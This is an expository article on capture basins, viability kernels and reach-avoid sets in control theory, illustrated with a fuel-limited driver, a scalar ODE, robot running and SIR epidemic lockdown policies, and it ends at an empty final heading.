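# Capture basins and reach-avoid sets: reaching a target while respecting constraints

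## Systems, constraints, targets and basins of attraction

A capture basin is the set of starting states from which a system can reach a target in finite time without leaving an allowed region on the way. Control engineers call it a reach-avoid set. The term "capture basin" comes from viability theory, the mathematics of systems that must respect limits as they change, which has applications ranging from economics to robotics. Examples in *Viability Theory* (Aubin, Bayen and Saint-Pierre, 2011) include studying the landing of an aircraft and planning the route of a small unmanned submarine.

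A car low on fuel illustrates most of the vocabulary. The driver must reach a station ahead before the tank is empty, without leaving the road.

### A driver, a road and a fuel station

The *state* of a system is a description of it at one moment, complete enough that knowing more about its past wouldn't help predict its future. For the driver, the state consists of the distance left to the station, the fuel left in the tank and the car's position across the width of the road. For example, the station might be 60 km away, with 4 litres of fuel left. An *evolution* is the path of states that the system follows over time. Here it describes how the distance shrinks, the tank drains and the car drifts a little left or right in its lane.

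A *control* is an input that someone can choose at each moment. The driver has two, speed and steering. Suppose the car burns 5 litres per 100 km at 80 km/h and 8 litres per 100 km at 120 km/h. At the lower speed it arrives after 45 minutes with one litre of fuel left. At the higher speed it runs out of fuel after 50 km.

Mathematicians write such a system as x' = f(x,u), where x is the state, u is the control, x' is the rate at which the state changes, and f is the rule that determines this rate. For a car, f describes its mechanics. At u = 80 km/h, the distance falls by 80 km and the fuel by 4 litres every hour. At u = 120 km/h, they fall by 120 km and 9.6 litres. A system with fixed dynamics, such as a ball rolling in a bowl, has no control and is written x' = f(x). If f is reasonably smooth, the ball has exactly one future from each starting state, whereas the car has many, depending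 on how the driver works the pedal and the wheel.

A *policy* is a rule that picks the control from the current state. *Beyond Basins of Attraction* (Heim and Spröwitz, 2018), a study of running robots, uses the word this way, for any function from a state to an action. *Operationalization of Topology of Sustainable Management to Estimate Qualitatively Different Regions* (Kittel, Koch and colleagues, 2017), a study of how societies might stay within environmental limits, instead uses "policy" for a function of time.

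A timetable fixed in advance and a policy, which chooses the speed from the current state, can do equally well until something unplanned happens. On a calm day, a driver who plans ten minutes at 120 km/h and then 80 km/h for the rest of the way uses 3.6 litres and arrives. If a headwind raises consumption by a fifth, the same timetable leaves the car out of fuel about 5 km short. A driver with a policy checks the gauge along the way. For example, the driver can go at 120 km/h only while the tank holds over 0.3 litres more than the remaining distance would take at 6 litres per 100 km, and at 80 km/h otherwise. In the headwind, this driver slows down after about 3 km and reaches the station with 0.3 litres left.

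The headwind is a *disturbance*, an input that affects the system but that the driver does not choose. Adding it to the equation as d gives x' = f(x,u,d). Disturbances make "can stay within limits" ambiguous, since it could mean in the expected weather only or in any weather within some range. *Robust Viability Analysis of a Controlled Epidemiological Model* (2017) uses the stricter meaning, under which a starting state qualifies only if a single strategy keeps the epidemic within its limits in every scenario in a given set.

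The *constraint set* K contains the states that the system may occupy. For the driver, these are the states with fuel in the tank and all four wheels on the road. A track across a field might save 20 km, but driving on it means leaving K. The *target set* C contains the states that count as arrival, where the car is at the station, on the road, with fuel still in the tank. Choosing C inside K matters because it rules out being towed to the station with an empty tank.

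### Where a system goes by itself

A driver who adopts a policy and never departs from it has in effect turned the car into a system with fixed dynamics, because u now depends on x and on nothing else. So it helps to know how fixed systems behave, and a single equation shows most of it:

x' = x − x³

The state is one number, and the system has no control input. The right-hand side factors into x(1 − x)(1 + x), which equals zero at −1, 0 and 1. A state where the rate of change is zero is an *equilibrium*, and a system that starts there stays there. Everywhere else, the sign of the expression gives the direction in which x moves. Between 0 and 1 it is positive (at 0.5 it equals 0.375), so x rises. Above 1 it is negative (at 2 it equals −6), so x falls. By symmetry, states below 0 move towards −1. The course notes *Autonomous scalar problems* use this equation to introduce the phase line, a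 drawing of the number line with arrows for the direction of flow.

An *attractor* is, roughly, a state or set of states that a system settles towards by itself and returns to after a small push. Here −1 and +1 are attractors. The *basin of attraction* of an attractor is the set of starting states from which the system converges to it, so the basin of +1 is every x above 0 and that of −1 is every x below 0. The notes *Attraction and Repulsion* (2001) define convergence more carefully for systems that move in discrete steps. A point belongs to the basin of a set A if, for every neighbourhood of A, however small, the system started at that point is inside the neighbourhood from some step onwards.

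The point 0, on the boundary between the two basins, is also an equilibrium, but an unstable one. A system that starts exactly at 0 stays there, but any push, however small, moves it into one of the basins. A system at rest at +1 returns there after a downward push of 0.9, because it lands at 0.1, which is still above 0. A push of 1.1 takes it to −0.1, and it ends up at −1. This is why people often use the size of a basin as a measure of robustness.

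One can also solve the equation outright. From a starting value x₀ above 0,

x(t) = 1 / √(1 + (1/x₀² − 1)e^(−2t))

Starting at 0.1, the system reaches about 0.26 after one unit of time, 0.90 after three and 0.998 after five. It never equals 1 because the exponential term never reaches zero, so it converges to 1 only as time goes to infinity.

An attractor can be a single point, but it can also be a loop that the system repeats, such as the gait of a walking machine. Heim and Spröwitz describe Tad McGeer's passive dynamic walker, a mechanical device with no motors or sensors that settles into a steady gait when it walks down a slope. Much of the research on legged robots has followed McGeer in looking for designs with a steady gait and a wide basin around it.

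### Staying within limits

Heim and Spröwitz think this research has studied too small a set. Their simplest model of a runner is a point mass on a springy leg. The state is measured once per hop, at the top of the flight. Because the total energy is constant, the state can be described by one number between 0 and 1, the fraction of the energy due to height rather than speed. The control is the angle at which the leg lands. The model fails if the body hits the ground or reverses direction.

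With a fixed landing angle, the model has stable gaits only for a narrow range of angles, and their basins of attraction are small. When the runner can choose a new angle at every hop, many states outside every basin become recoverable. The criterion is then whether the runner can avoid falling at every hop, even if it never repeats a stride or settles into a gait.

The *viability kernel* of K, written Viab(K), is the set of states in K from which at least one evolution stays in K forever. A state belongs to the kernel if some sequence of controls keeps the system in K, even if many others would take it out. Aubin (1999), in *The Method of Characteristics Revisited*, uses "invariance" for the stronger property that every evolution stays in K. When the dynamics are fixed and each state has a unique future, viability and invariance are the same.

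The equation x' = x − x³ has no controls, so its kernels are easy to find. If K is the interval from 0.5 to 2, the system moves toward 1 from any starting point and stays inside, so the kernel is all of K. If K is the interval from −0.5 to 0.5, every state except 0 eventually leaves, so the kernel is the single point 0, and any disturbance that moves the system off 0 eventually makes it leave K. If K is the interval from 0.2 to 0.8, the kernel is empty, because a system that starts at 0.2 passes 0.8 after about 1.9 units of time and one that starts anywhere else in the interval leaves sooner. Aubin calls a set like this a *repeller*, meaning that every evolution that starts in it leaves in finite time. This interval lies entirely within the basin of +1, so a state can be certain to converge and still be unable to stay within its constraints.

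There is a quicker way to decide whether a system can remain in a whole set. Mitio Nagumo proved in 1942 that, for a closed set, it is enough to check that the velocity at each point does not point out of the set. This is always true in the interior, so only the boundary needs checking. The system can stay in the interval from 0.5 to 2 because the velocity points inward at both ends, with values of +0.375 at 0.5 and −6 at 2. It cannot stay in the interval from 0.2 to 0.8 because the velocity at 0.8 is +0.288, which points outward.

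Controls can enlarge the viability kernel. Kittel and colleagues illustrate this with ducklings on a river whose right-hand side is full of predators. The ducklings can stay safe for ever in the nest without swimming, and in the calmer water around it by swimming against the current. The nest is the viability kernel of the safe region when the ducklings can only drift, and the larger area is the kernel when they can also swim. Kittel and colleagues distinguish the two kernels because people can usually influence a system like the global climate a little but cannot steer it at will.

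From a state outside the kernel, no control can keep the system within its constraints forever. *Collective management of environmental commons with multiple usages* (2021) models a lake that receives runoff from neighbouring farms, with limits on the state of the lake and on the farmers' activity. If the state is outside the kernel, then even under the most severe restrictions either the lake becomes eutrophic (overloaded with nutrients) or the farming becomes unsustainable. A state can therefore satisfy the constraints now and still be outside the kernel, though how common such states are depends on the system. They are rare in Heim and Spröwitz's running models, where almost every hop that avoids an immediate fall leads to a state from which the runner can keep going indefinitely.

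A viability kernel doesn't show how much freedom the controller has. Heim and Spröwitz compared the simple springy leg with a jointed one whose stiffness varies as it bends. The two have the same viability kernel, but the jointed leg has far more combinations of state and landing angle that keep the runner going. They also describe an extreme case in which every state is viable and only one action in each state keeps it that way. The kernel is then as large as possible, but a small error in the action is enough to make the system fail.

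A system can satisfy its constraints without converging to a point. *Viable Control of an Epidemiological Model* (2015) studies which starting conditions allow a fumigation policy that keeps infections within a cap at every later time. The problem has no end date, and infections may keep rising and falling within the cap without settling at any level.

Aubin and colleagues trace viability theory to a 1976 attempt to express mathematically the title of the biologist Jacques Monod's book *Chance and Necessity*. Chance became a system with several possible velocities at each state, and necessity became the requirement that the state always remain in K. Jean-Pierre Aubin, the French mathematician behind the theory, had economics and biology in mind more than engineering. In *A Nontechnical Presentation of Viability Theory*, Aubin (1982) contrasted it with optimal control, which scores each trajectory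 and picks the best. That method assumes a decision maker who has information about the future and decides once, at the start. Viability theory keeps any trajectory that obeys the constraints at each instant. He called it a "young theory" and thought it was too early to apply it as an engineer would. His 1991 book *Viability Theory* became the standard reference, and the 2011 volume with Bayen and Saint-Pierre, which includes the aircraft and submarine examples, serves as its second edition.

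Neither the basin of attraction nor the viability kernel describes what the driver wants. The basin contains every state from which the system converges, whatever path it takes. Forbidding the stretch between 0.4 and 0.6 in the equation x' = x − x³ leaves the basin of +1 unchanged, although the evolution from 0.1 must cross that stretch. The viability kernel accounts for the constraints but not for the target. A driver who pulls over and switches off the engine can remain on the road with fuel in the tank indefinitely, so the kernel includes every state in K from which the car can safely stop, even if no driver could reach the station from there.

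## What a capture basin contains

A state is in the capture basin if a single journey from it meets both demands, the target and the constraints. In symbols:

Capt(K,C) = { x₀ ∈ K : for some evolution x(·) starting at x₀ and some time T ≥ 0, x(T) ∈ C and x(t) ∈ K for all t from 0 to T }

Here x₀ is the starting state and x(·) is a whole evolution, while x(t) is its state at time t. One suitable evolution is enough. The driver with 4 litres and 60 km to go is in the capture basin because 80 km/h works, even though 120 km/h doesn't. The arrival time T can be very large and can differ between starting states, but it must be finite, so an evolution that approaches C forever without reaching it does not qualify. The condition on x(t) applies at every moment up to and including T, but not afterwards. Since T may be zero, every state in C belongs to the basin.

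Aubin and Lesne, in *Constructing and exploring wells of energy landscapes*, state the definition using sets of velocities instead of controls. They assign each state x a set F(x) of velocities the system may have there, and an evolution is any path whose velocity at each state x lies in F(x). For a controlled system, F(x) is the set of all f(x,u) for permitted inputs u. The notation also suits a physicist who knows roughly how fast a system can change but has no formula for the rate.

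### Hitting times and exit times

The *hitting time* of an evolution is the first moment when it is in C, and its *exit time* is the first moment when it is outside K. If there is no such moment, the time is infinite. A state belongs to the capture basin exactly when some evolution from it has a finite hitting time that is no later than its exit time.

The equivalence has a short proof. Suppose an evolution hits C at a finite time and has not left K before then. It is in K until the hitting time and in C at that time. Since C lies inside K, the evolution satisfies the definition. (This assumes that C is closed, meaning that it contains its boundary. Otherwise there might be no first moment of arrival.) Conversely, an evolution that reaches C at time T without having left K has a hitting time of at most T and an exit time of at least T.

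At 80 km/h the driver reaches the station after 45 minutes, which is the hitting time. If the car kept going past the station, the tank would run dry 60 minutes after the start, which is the exit time. At 120 km/h the exit time is 25 minutes and the hitting time is infinite, because the car stops 10 km short. Aubin subtracts the exit time from the hitting time, which gives −15 minutes at 80 km/h, and takes the lowest value over all evolutions from the same state. The state is in the basin if that value is zero or less.

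The hitting time and the exit time must come from the same journey. Suppose a driver has 2.5 litres left, which lasts 50 km at the car's most economical speed of 80 km/h. That is not enough to reach the station by road. The track across the field is 20 km shorter, so the driver could take it and arrive in about half an hour with half a litre to spare, but would leave K on turning off the road. A driver who parks at the roadside never leaves K but never arrives. The best hitting time is therefore about half an hour and the best exit time is infinite, but no single journey reaches the station within the constraints.

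The parked driver also shows why the test needs the word "finite". That driver's hitting and exit times are both infinite, so if infinity counts as "no later than" infinity, the test without that word would admit a driver who never reaches the target. Aubin avoids the problem by assuming that K is a repeller, which makes every exit time finite. Many constraint sets are not repellers, and for those the test must explicitly require a finite hitting time. Omitting the requirement gives a different set, which is useful in its own right.

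### Names, and targets outside the constraint set

In Aubin's 1999 notes, "capture basin" means the set of states from which the system can reach C, whether or not it stays in K on the way. He calls the constrained set the "viable-capture basin". Aubin and Lesne still use the longer name in their definition, but use the shorter one in the heading of a theorem about the same set. Fisac, Chen and colleagues (2014), in *Reach-Avoid Problems with Time-Varying Dynamics, Targets and Constraints*, treat "capture basin", "backwards reachable set" and "reach-avoid set" as synonyms. "Backwards reachable set" is the most likely of these names to confuse, since the paper also uses it for problems without constraints.

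Writers also differ on whether the target must lie in K. Kittel and colleagues let the target be any set of states and apply the constraint only at times strictly before T. Their version can describe a diver who must stay in the water until she gets to the boat. The boat is not in the water, so requiring her to be in K on arrival would make the task impossible. Fisac and colleagues also allow targets that extend outside K, but they apply the constraint up to and including the moment of arrival.

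Either convention can be expressed with a target C that lies inside the constraint set K, so assuming this from the start loses no generality. Replacing K with K ∪ C lets the system arrive outside the original K. Nothing else changes, because until the system first reaches C it must still be in the original K. Replacing C with C ∩ K requires the system to satisfy the constraint on arrival.

### An example with one state and one control

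Add a control to the equation from the previous section:

x' = x − x³ + u, with u between −0.2 and 0.2

Let K be the interval from −0.5 to 1.5 and C the interval from 0.9 to 1.1. The system drifts towards 1 or −1. The control can speed up or slow down this drift and, where the drift is weak, reverse it.

The best way to reach C from below is to push upwards as hard as possible, with u = 0.2. The velocity is then x − x³ + 0.2, which is zero at about −0.879, −0.209 and 1.088. Between −0.209 and 1.088 it is positive, so the system climbs past 0.9. Just below −0.209 it is negative. At −0.3, for example, the drift is −0.273 and the control can cancel only 0.2 of it, so the system falls and leaves K at −0.5. Above C no control is needed. At 1.1 the drift is −0.231, so the system moves down into C even if the control opposes it.

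The capture basin is therefore (−0.209, 1.5], which excludes −0.209 itself. At that state, the system can hold still with u = 0.2 and falls with any weaker push, so it can remain in K forever but can never reach the target. The viability kernel of K is [−0.209, 1.5], which includes this state.

The fastest arrival takes about 2.1 units of time from 0, 2.8 from −0.1 and 5.5 from −0.2. Very close to the edge at −0.209, the arrival time grows by roughly 2.65 units each time the remaining distance to the edge shrinks tenfold. The arrival time is finite everywhere inside the basin but has no upper limit, which is why the edge itself is not in the basin.

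### Reaching, staying, or either

Three relatives of the capture basin come from small changes to its definition. The table gives their values in the example.

| Set | Starting states from which … | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Capt(K,C) | some evolution reaches C and stays in K until then | −0.209 < x ≤ 1.5 |
| Viab(K,C) | some evolution stays in K forever, or until it reaches C | −0.209 ≤ x ≤ 1.5 |
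| Abs(K,C) | every evolution reaches C and stays in K until then | 0.9 ≤ x ≤ 1.5 |
| Capt(K,C) with deadline 2 | some evolution reaches C within 2 time units and stays in K until then | 0.015 ≤ x ≤ 1.5 |

Viab(K,C), the *viability kernel with target*, is the set that results from the hitting-time test when infinity counts as no later than infinity. The parked driver belongs to it. It relates to the capture basin by a simple identity, in which K∖C stands for the part of K outside C:

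Viab(K,C) = Capt(K,C) ∪ Viab(K∖C)

To prove the identity, take a state in Viab(K,C) and an evolution from it that either stays in K forever or stays in K until it reaches C. If the evolution reaches C, it stays in K until then, so the state is in the capture basin. If it never reaches C, it stays in K∖C forever, so the state is in Viab(K∖C). Conversely, a state in the capture basin is in Viab(K,C) by definition, and so is a state in Viab(K∖C), because an evolution that stays in K∖C forever also stays in K. The proof uses nothing about the dynamics, so the identity holds for any system.

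The two sets on the right can overlap, and in the example they overlap a great deal. From any start between 0.209 and 0.9, the controller can avoid C by applying u = −0.2, which makes the system settle at 0.879, just short of the target. From any start between −0.209 and 0.209, the controller can hold the system still. So Viab(K∖C) is everything from −0.209 up to but not including 0.9. From every state in this set except −0.209, the controller can choose whether to reach C or avoid it.

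In this example Viab(K,C) equals the ordinary viability kernel of K, because a system that reaches C can stay there. More generally, Kittel and colleagues note that if the system can remain in the target forever, every state in the capture basin is also in the viability kernel of K. If it can't, the kernel may be much smaller than the basin. For example, if K runs from 0.3 to 0.6 and C from 0.5 to 0.6, the drift throughout K is at least 0.273, which is more than the control can cancel. Every evolution therefore rises through C and leaves K at 0.6, so the viability kernel of K is empty and the capture basin is all of K.

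If K is the whole state space, the constraint never binds, every exit time is infinite, and Capt(K,C) contains all the states from which the system can reach C. In the example, enlarging K in this way adds only the states above 1.5. The lower edge stays at −0.209 because the limit there comes from the weakness of the control, not from K. Viab(K,C) becomes the entire state space, since no evolution can leave it, so it cannot describe the goal of reaching C.

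At the opposite extreme, the target is empty and the only goal is to stay in K. No evolution can reach an empty set, so the capture basin is empty even if the system can stay in K forever. The viability kernel with target, Viab(K,C), reduces to Viab(K), which is the right answer for this goal. So the capture basin alone does not handle both reaching a target and staying within constraints. Viab(K,C) comes closer, but only because it counts a system that stays in K and never reaches the target as a success.

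When K∖C is a repeller, Viab(K∖C) is empty, so by the identity Viab(K,C) equals the capture basin. Every trajectory then leaves K∖C in finite time, so one that never violates the constraints must reach the target.

One can also fix the starting state and ask which values of a system parameter put that state in Viab(K,C). Part of the chapter *Viability and Capturability Properties of Evolutionary Systems* in *Viability Theory*, by Aubin and colleagues, covers problems of this kind. Suppose the parameter is the largest push the control can deliver. From −0.3, a maximum of exactly 0.273 lets the system hold still, which is enough for Viab(K,C), and any larger maximum lets it reach C. To capture every state in K, down to −0.5, the maximum must exceed 0.375.

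### When someone else has a say

The definition of the capture basin assumes that someone can choose the evolution. If nobody controls u, as with a gust of wind, a state is safe only if every evolution from it succeeds. Aubin and Lesne call the set of such states the *absorption basin*, Abs(K,C). It lies inside the capture basin and is often much smaller.

In the example, the absorption basin runs from 0.9 to 1.5. States in C are already at the target, and a system that starts above C falls to 1.1 within about 1.2 time units, whatever the wind. A system that starts below 0.9 may never reach C, because a steady downward wind of 0.2 leaves it stuck at 0.879 or lower. The state 0.89 is therefore outside the absorption basin, even though it is only 0.01 from the target.

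The two kinds of basin also differ when there are several targets. If a driver would accept either of two stations, the capture basin of the pair is the union of the two stations' capture basins, because any journey that reaches one of the stations starts in that station's basin. The absorption basin of a pair, however, can be larger than the union of the separate absorption basins. For example, a leaf floating towards a fork in a stream is certain to enter one of the branches, but which one may be uncertain.

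Most real problems lie between these cases, with a controller choosing one input and a disturbance supplying another. Fisac and colleagues treat this as a game between an "attacker", who steers the system towards the target, and a "defender", who tries to stop it from arriving or to force it out of the constraint set. Their reach-avoid set contains the states from which the attacker succeeds whatever the defender does. Suppose a disturbance d of up to 0.1 in either direction acts on the example, so that x' = x − x³ + u + d. In the worst case, the controller's net upward push is only 0.1. The lower edge of the basin then rises from −0.209 to about −0.101, so the controller can no longer guarantee reaching the target from −0.15, as it could without the disturbance.

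With two players, the outcome can depend on which one sees the other's move. Fisac and colleagues define one set for the case in which the defender can respond at each instant to the attacker's current input, and another for the case in which the attacker can respond to the defender's. The attacker can win from at least as many states when it has this advantage as when the defender has it. In the equation above, the advantage makes no difference, because each side's best move is to push as hard as possible whatever the other does.

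### Deadlines

The plain capture basin sets no time limit. With a deadline, a state qualifies only if some evolution from it reaches the target in time. In the example, a deadline of 2 excludes the state 0, because the fastest arrival from there takes about 2.1. The minimum starting state for that deadline is 0.015. A deadline of 1 raises the minimum to about 0.37. As the deadline gets later, the minimum falls towards −0.209 but never reaches it.

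Reaching a target by time T is a different requirement from being in it at time T. Bouhmady, Serhani and Raissi (2025), in *Dynamic Decision Modeling for Viable Short and Long Term Production Policies*, model a manufacturer who adjusts price and advertising to keep output and stock within fixed ranges. They treat quality as constant over the short term, which for a mobile phone might be the twelve months before the next model. The target C is a corner of the permitted region where output and stock are both high, and the firm has to be there at the final date. A firm that enters C halfway through the year and then leaves has reached it by the deadline but may not be in it on that date. If the firm can always hold its position once it arrives, as the system in the example can, the same starting states satisfy both requirements.

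Aubin and Lesne also need exact arrival times, in their case to study landscapes. A landscape is a function that gives each state a height, such as the energy of each shape a protein can take. A "well of duration T" consists of the states from which a system with a limited speed can stay at or below a chosen height and be exactly at that height at time T. For example, suppose a valley has height x² at position x, its rim is at height 1, and the system's top speed is 1. The well of duration 0.25 contains only the positions in the valley within 0.25 of the rim. The bottom is one unit from the rim, so from duration 1 onwards the well contains the whole valley. The constraint set here is everything at or below the rim, and the target is the rim.

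Their method turns the deadline T into an ordinary target by adding a clock τ to the state, with τ' = −1 and a starting value of T. To be in C exactly at time T, the system must reach a state where x is in C and τ = 0. To reach C by time T, it must reach a state where x is in C and τ ≥ 0. The constraints become x in K and τ ≥ 0. Because the clock always runs out, this enlarged constraint set is a repeller. No trajectory can stay in it forever without reaching the target, so the capture basin and the viability kernel with target coincide.

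The clock also makes staying in K for a fixed period a capture problem. If the target is all of K with the clock at zero, an evolution reaches it without leaving the constraint set exactly when it stays in K for the whole period. For example, the target for keeping a lake clean for fifty years is a clean lake at the end of the fiftieth year. Only an open-ended goal of staying, such as keeping the lake clean forever, is not a capture problem.

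### Steering an epidemic under an intensive-care limit

The fumigation policies in the previous section only had to keep infections below a cap. Avram, Freddi and Goreac (2021), in *Optimal Control of a SIR Epidemic With ICU Constraints and Target Objectives*, add a destination. The state consists of the share s of the population that is still susceptible and the share i that is infected. The control is the contact rate b, which the authorities can lower by restricting contact between people:

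s' = −b·s·i

i' = b·s·i − γ·i

The first line gives the rate at which susceptible people catch the disease. In the second, γ is the rate at which infected people recover. Infections grow while b·s is above γ and shrink once it is below. The constraint is that i must never exceed a level intensive-care units can handle.

In their simulations γ is 0.06 per day, b is 0.16 without restrictions and 0.08 under the strictest lockdown, and the limit on i is 2%. Under that lockdown infections shrink once fewer than 75% of people are susceptible. The authorities can therefore always stop infections from rising when s is at or below 75% and i is at or below 2%, so such a population is controllable. Avram and colleagues prove that the states from which infections can be kept within the limit forever are the capture basin of this controllable region, plus the states with no infections. These extra states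 are the Viab(K∖C) part of the identity, and they are included for the same reason as −0.209 in the example. With nobody infected nothing changes, so a fully susceptible population stays within the limit without ever approaching the target.

They also find an exact formula for the edge of the basin. For s above 75%, the largest admissible share of infected people is

i = 0.02 − s + 0.75 + 0.75·ln(s/0.75)

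When 85% of the population is susceptible, infections can be kept under the limit only if at most about 1.4% are infected at the start. This maximum falls to zero when the susceptible share is just under 94%. Above that share, no permitted policy can keep infections under the limit once anyone is infected. In a fully susceptible population, infections peak at about 3.4% even if the strictest lockdown starts with the first case.

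Avram and colleagues then look for the policy that stays within the limit with the least restriction and ends with s below 37.5%, where infections shrink without any restrictions. If 85% of people are susceptible and 0.1% are infected at the start, the best policy imposes no restrictions for about 38 days, until the state reaches the edge of the capture basin with 1.7% infected. The strictest lockdown follows for about 60 days, while s falls to 75% and i rises slowly to 2%. Over the next 310 days or so, the authorities gradually relax the restrictions, keeping i at exactly 2%, and lift them altogether when s reaches 37.5%.

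The policy relies on a perfect model and perfect measurements, because it follows the edge of the basin with no margin. At the edge, only the strictest lockdown works. If the authorities wait until infections reach the limit, they start about two and a half days later. The constraint is still satisfied at that point, but the state has already left the capture basin, and infections peak at about 2.3% even under the strictest lockdown.

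## Building a capture basin step by step

The definition of a capture basin refers to whole journeys, and there are usually far too many of them to check one by one. It is easier to work backwards from the target. Suppose for now that the system moves in discrete steps, so that each state has a list of possible next states. For any set of states Z, let Pre(Z) be the set of states from which some control leads into Z in one step, and define the operator

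F(Z) = C ∪ (K ∩ Pre(Z))

F(Z) contains the target and every state in K with a move into Z. If Z contains the states already known to succeed, F(Z) contains the states known to succeed after looking one step further back.

### Growing and shrinking

The construction starts with the empty set and applies F repeatedly. The first application gives C, because no move leads into the empty set. The second adds the states in K that are one step from C, the third adds those two steps away, and so on. After n applications, the set contains exactly the states that can reach C in at most n − 1 steps without leaving K. Every path that reaches C does so in a finite number of steps, so the union of these sets is Capt(K,C).

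A *fixed point* of F is a set Z with F(Z) = Z. The capture basin is a fixed point because looking one more step back adds nothing to it. It is also the least fixed point, meaning that every other one contains it. Enlarging Z never removes points from F(Z), and every fixed point contains the empty set. Applying F repeatedly to the empty set and to the fixed point therefore shows that the fixed point contains every set in the growing sequence.

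The iteration can also start from K. The first application of F removes the states outside C whose every move leaves K. Each later application removes the states outside C whose every move leaves K or leads to a state already removed. After n applications, the remaining states are those that can stay in K for n steps or reach C sooner. In a finite system the removals eventually stop, and the remaining set is Viab(K,C). This is the greatest fixed point of F, because every fixed point lies inside K and therefore inside every set in the shrinking sequence.

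A system with six states, a, b, c, d, e and g, shows the difference. Its possible moves are a→b, a→e, b→g, c→c, c→e, d→e and e→g. The target is g, and the constraint set K contains every state except e.

| Applications of F | Growing from ∅ | Shrinking from K |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | ∅ | {a, b, c, d, g} |
| 1 | {g} | {a, b, c, g} |
| 2 | {b, g} | {a, b, c, g} |
| 3 | {a, b, g} | {a, b, c, g} |
| 4 | {a, b, g} | {a, b, c, g} |

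Both b and e are one step from the target g, but only b is in K. The growing set never includes c or d, because they can reach g only through e. The shrinking sequence drops d immediately because its only move is to e. It keeps c, which can move to itself forever and so, like the parked driver, stay in K without ever reaching g.

The only move from c that stays in K leads back to c, so a fixed point can either include c or exclude it. Growing the set starts with c outside and never adds it, while shrinking the set starts with c inside and never removes it.

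The set of states that can reach the target is built by adding states, whereas the set of states that can stay in K forever is found by removing them. A state that reaches the target does so at a definite step and needs no further checking, so one can start with no states and add each success. No number of steps in K proves that a state can stay forever, but a failure to stay happens at a definite step. One therefore starts by assuming that every state in K can stay and removes the failures.

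If a state has infinitely many moves, shrinking may not reach the viability kernel even after infinitely many rounds. Suppose a state r leads to the start of infinitely many corridors, one of each length, and every corridor ends outside K. The system can stay in K for any finite number of steps by entering a long enough corridor, so r survives every round. But no corridor lasts forever, so r isn't in the viability kernel. Applying F once more, after the infinitely many rounds, removes r. When every state has finitely many moves, the infinite sequence of rounds is always enough.

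The growing sequence also gives a policy, which moves from each state to one that joined in an earlier round until it reaches the target. From a, which joined in round 3, the path is a→b→g. Staying inside the basin is not enough to reach the target. If c had an extra move c→b, it would join the basin in round 3, but a controller that only avoided leaving the basin could still choose c→c every time.

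Aubin and Lesne use the same recursion, which they credit to Patrick Saint-Pierre, to compute the wells of a landscape. Each round widens the set by the distance the system can cover in one time step, then removes every point above the rim. With a time step of 0.25, the set fills the whole valley from the previous section in four rounds. To climb out in exactly four steps, the system moves at each step into the well whose duration is one step shorter.

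The six-state system has only two fixed points, {a, b, g} and {a, b, c, g}. In any finite system, the least and greatest fixed points differ exactly when K∖C contains a loop from which the system can't reach the target within K. If c had no move to itself, shrinking would remove c along with d, and both procedures would end at {a, b, g}.

Another characterization of the capture basin works even when such loops exist. Aubin and Lesne quote a result of Aubin and Catté that Capt(K,C) is the only set D between C and K for which D = Capt(K,D) = Capt(D,C). The first equality means that no state outside D can reach D within K, which rules out {b, g} because a can reach b. The second means that every state in D can reach C without leaving D, which rules out {a, b, c, g} because c cannot.

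### When there is no next step

In continuous time a system has no next state, so a condition on directions has to replace Pre. In the early 1930s Georges Bouligand and Francesco Severi independently introduced what Aubin calls the *contingent cone*. For a state x in a set D, the contingent cone T_D(x) contains the directions v in which one can move from x and stay in D, up to an error that becomes negligible compared with the distance travelled. Formally, v belongs to T_D(x) if there are step lengths h₁, h₂, … shrinking to zero and directions v₁, v₂, … approaching v such that x + hₙvₙ is in D for every n.

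At an interior point of D, the cone contains every direction. At the left end of an interval, it contains zero and every vector pointing right. At a corner of a square, it is the quarter-plane between the two sides, and at a point on a smooth curve, it is the tangent line.

With this definition, Nagumo's theorem, which the first section used for intervals, applies to closed sets of any shape. If the velocity at every point of a closed set lies in the contingent cone there, the system can stay in the set. Aubin extends this to targets by checking the velocity only at states that have not yet arrived. Suppose K is a closed repeller, so that every evolution leaves it in finite time, and C is closed. Then the capture basin is the largest closed set D, containing C and contained in K, such that

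f(x) ∈ T_D(x) for every x in D outside C

Aubin proves this for systems without controls. Aubin and Lesne give a version with controls, in which at least one of the available velocities at x must lie in T_D(x). Here only K∖C has to be a repeller. They also assume that the set of velocities doesn't grow too fast or make certain kinds of jumps from state to state, and that any mixture of two available velocities is also available. The last assumption is mild, because switching rapidly between two controls has nearly the same effect as a mixture.

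In the driver example, the state consists of the distance s to the station and the fuel q in the tank. K contains all states with s ≥ 0 and q ≥ 0, so arriving with an empty tank counts, and the driver must keep to a speed between 80 and 120 km/h. The car burns 5 litres per 100 km at 80 km/h and more at higher speeds, so the capture basin consists of the states in K with q ≥ 0.05s. On the edge q = 0.05s, 80 km/h is the only suitable speed, because it moves the state along the edge and any faster speed takes it below. Above the edge, any allowed speed will do for the moment.

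If the driver may also park, zero becomes an available velocity. Zero lies in every contingent cone, so K itself passes the test, even though it contains the state with 60 km to go and one litre left. The theorem doesn't apply here because K∖C is no longer a repeller.

The first half of the proof shows that any closed D that passes the test lies in the capture basin. Take a state x in D outside C, and among the evolutions from x, pick one that stays in D for as long as possible. Such an evolution exists because the longest stay is finite and because every sequence of evolutions from x has a subsequence that converges to another evolution from x. Let y be the state where the chosen evolution is about to leave D. If y were not in C, Nagumo's theorem would provide an evolution from y that stays in D a little longer. Joining the two would give a stay longer than the longest, which is impossible.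 So y is in C, and the evolution reaches it without leaving K, which puts x in the capture basin.

The second half shows that the capture basin itself passes the test. Every state on a path from the basin to C is also in the basin, so the system can set off toward C without leaving the basin. The basin is also closed, because the time an evolution can spend in K is bounded near any given state. Arrival times therefore cannot grow without bound the way they do near −0.209 in the main numerical example.

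The repeller condition matters in both halves. Without it, the longest stay in D may be infinite, in which case there is no last state y. The test on D is the continuous counterpart of requiring that D be contained in F(D), meaning that every state in D is either in the target or can move on without leaving D. The largest set of this kind is the greatest fixed point, Viab(K,C). The previous section showed that it equals the capture basin when K∖C is a repeller. In the main numerical example, K∖C isn't a repeller, and the largest closed set that passes the test contains the edge at −0.209 as well as the capture basin.

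Many smaller sets also pass the test. The target C always does, since it has no states outside C to check. To single out the basin, Aubin and Lesne also require that any evolution within K that arrives in D was already in D at earlier times. In the driver's case this rules out D = C, because a car one kilometre from the station with fuel to spare can enter C from outside. If the velocities also vary smoothly enough with the state, the basin is the only closed set that meets both conditions.

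### Saint-Pierre's grid

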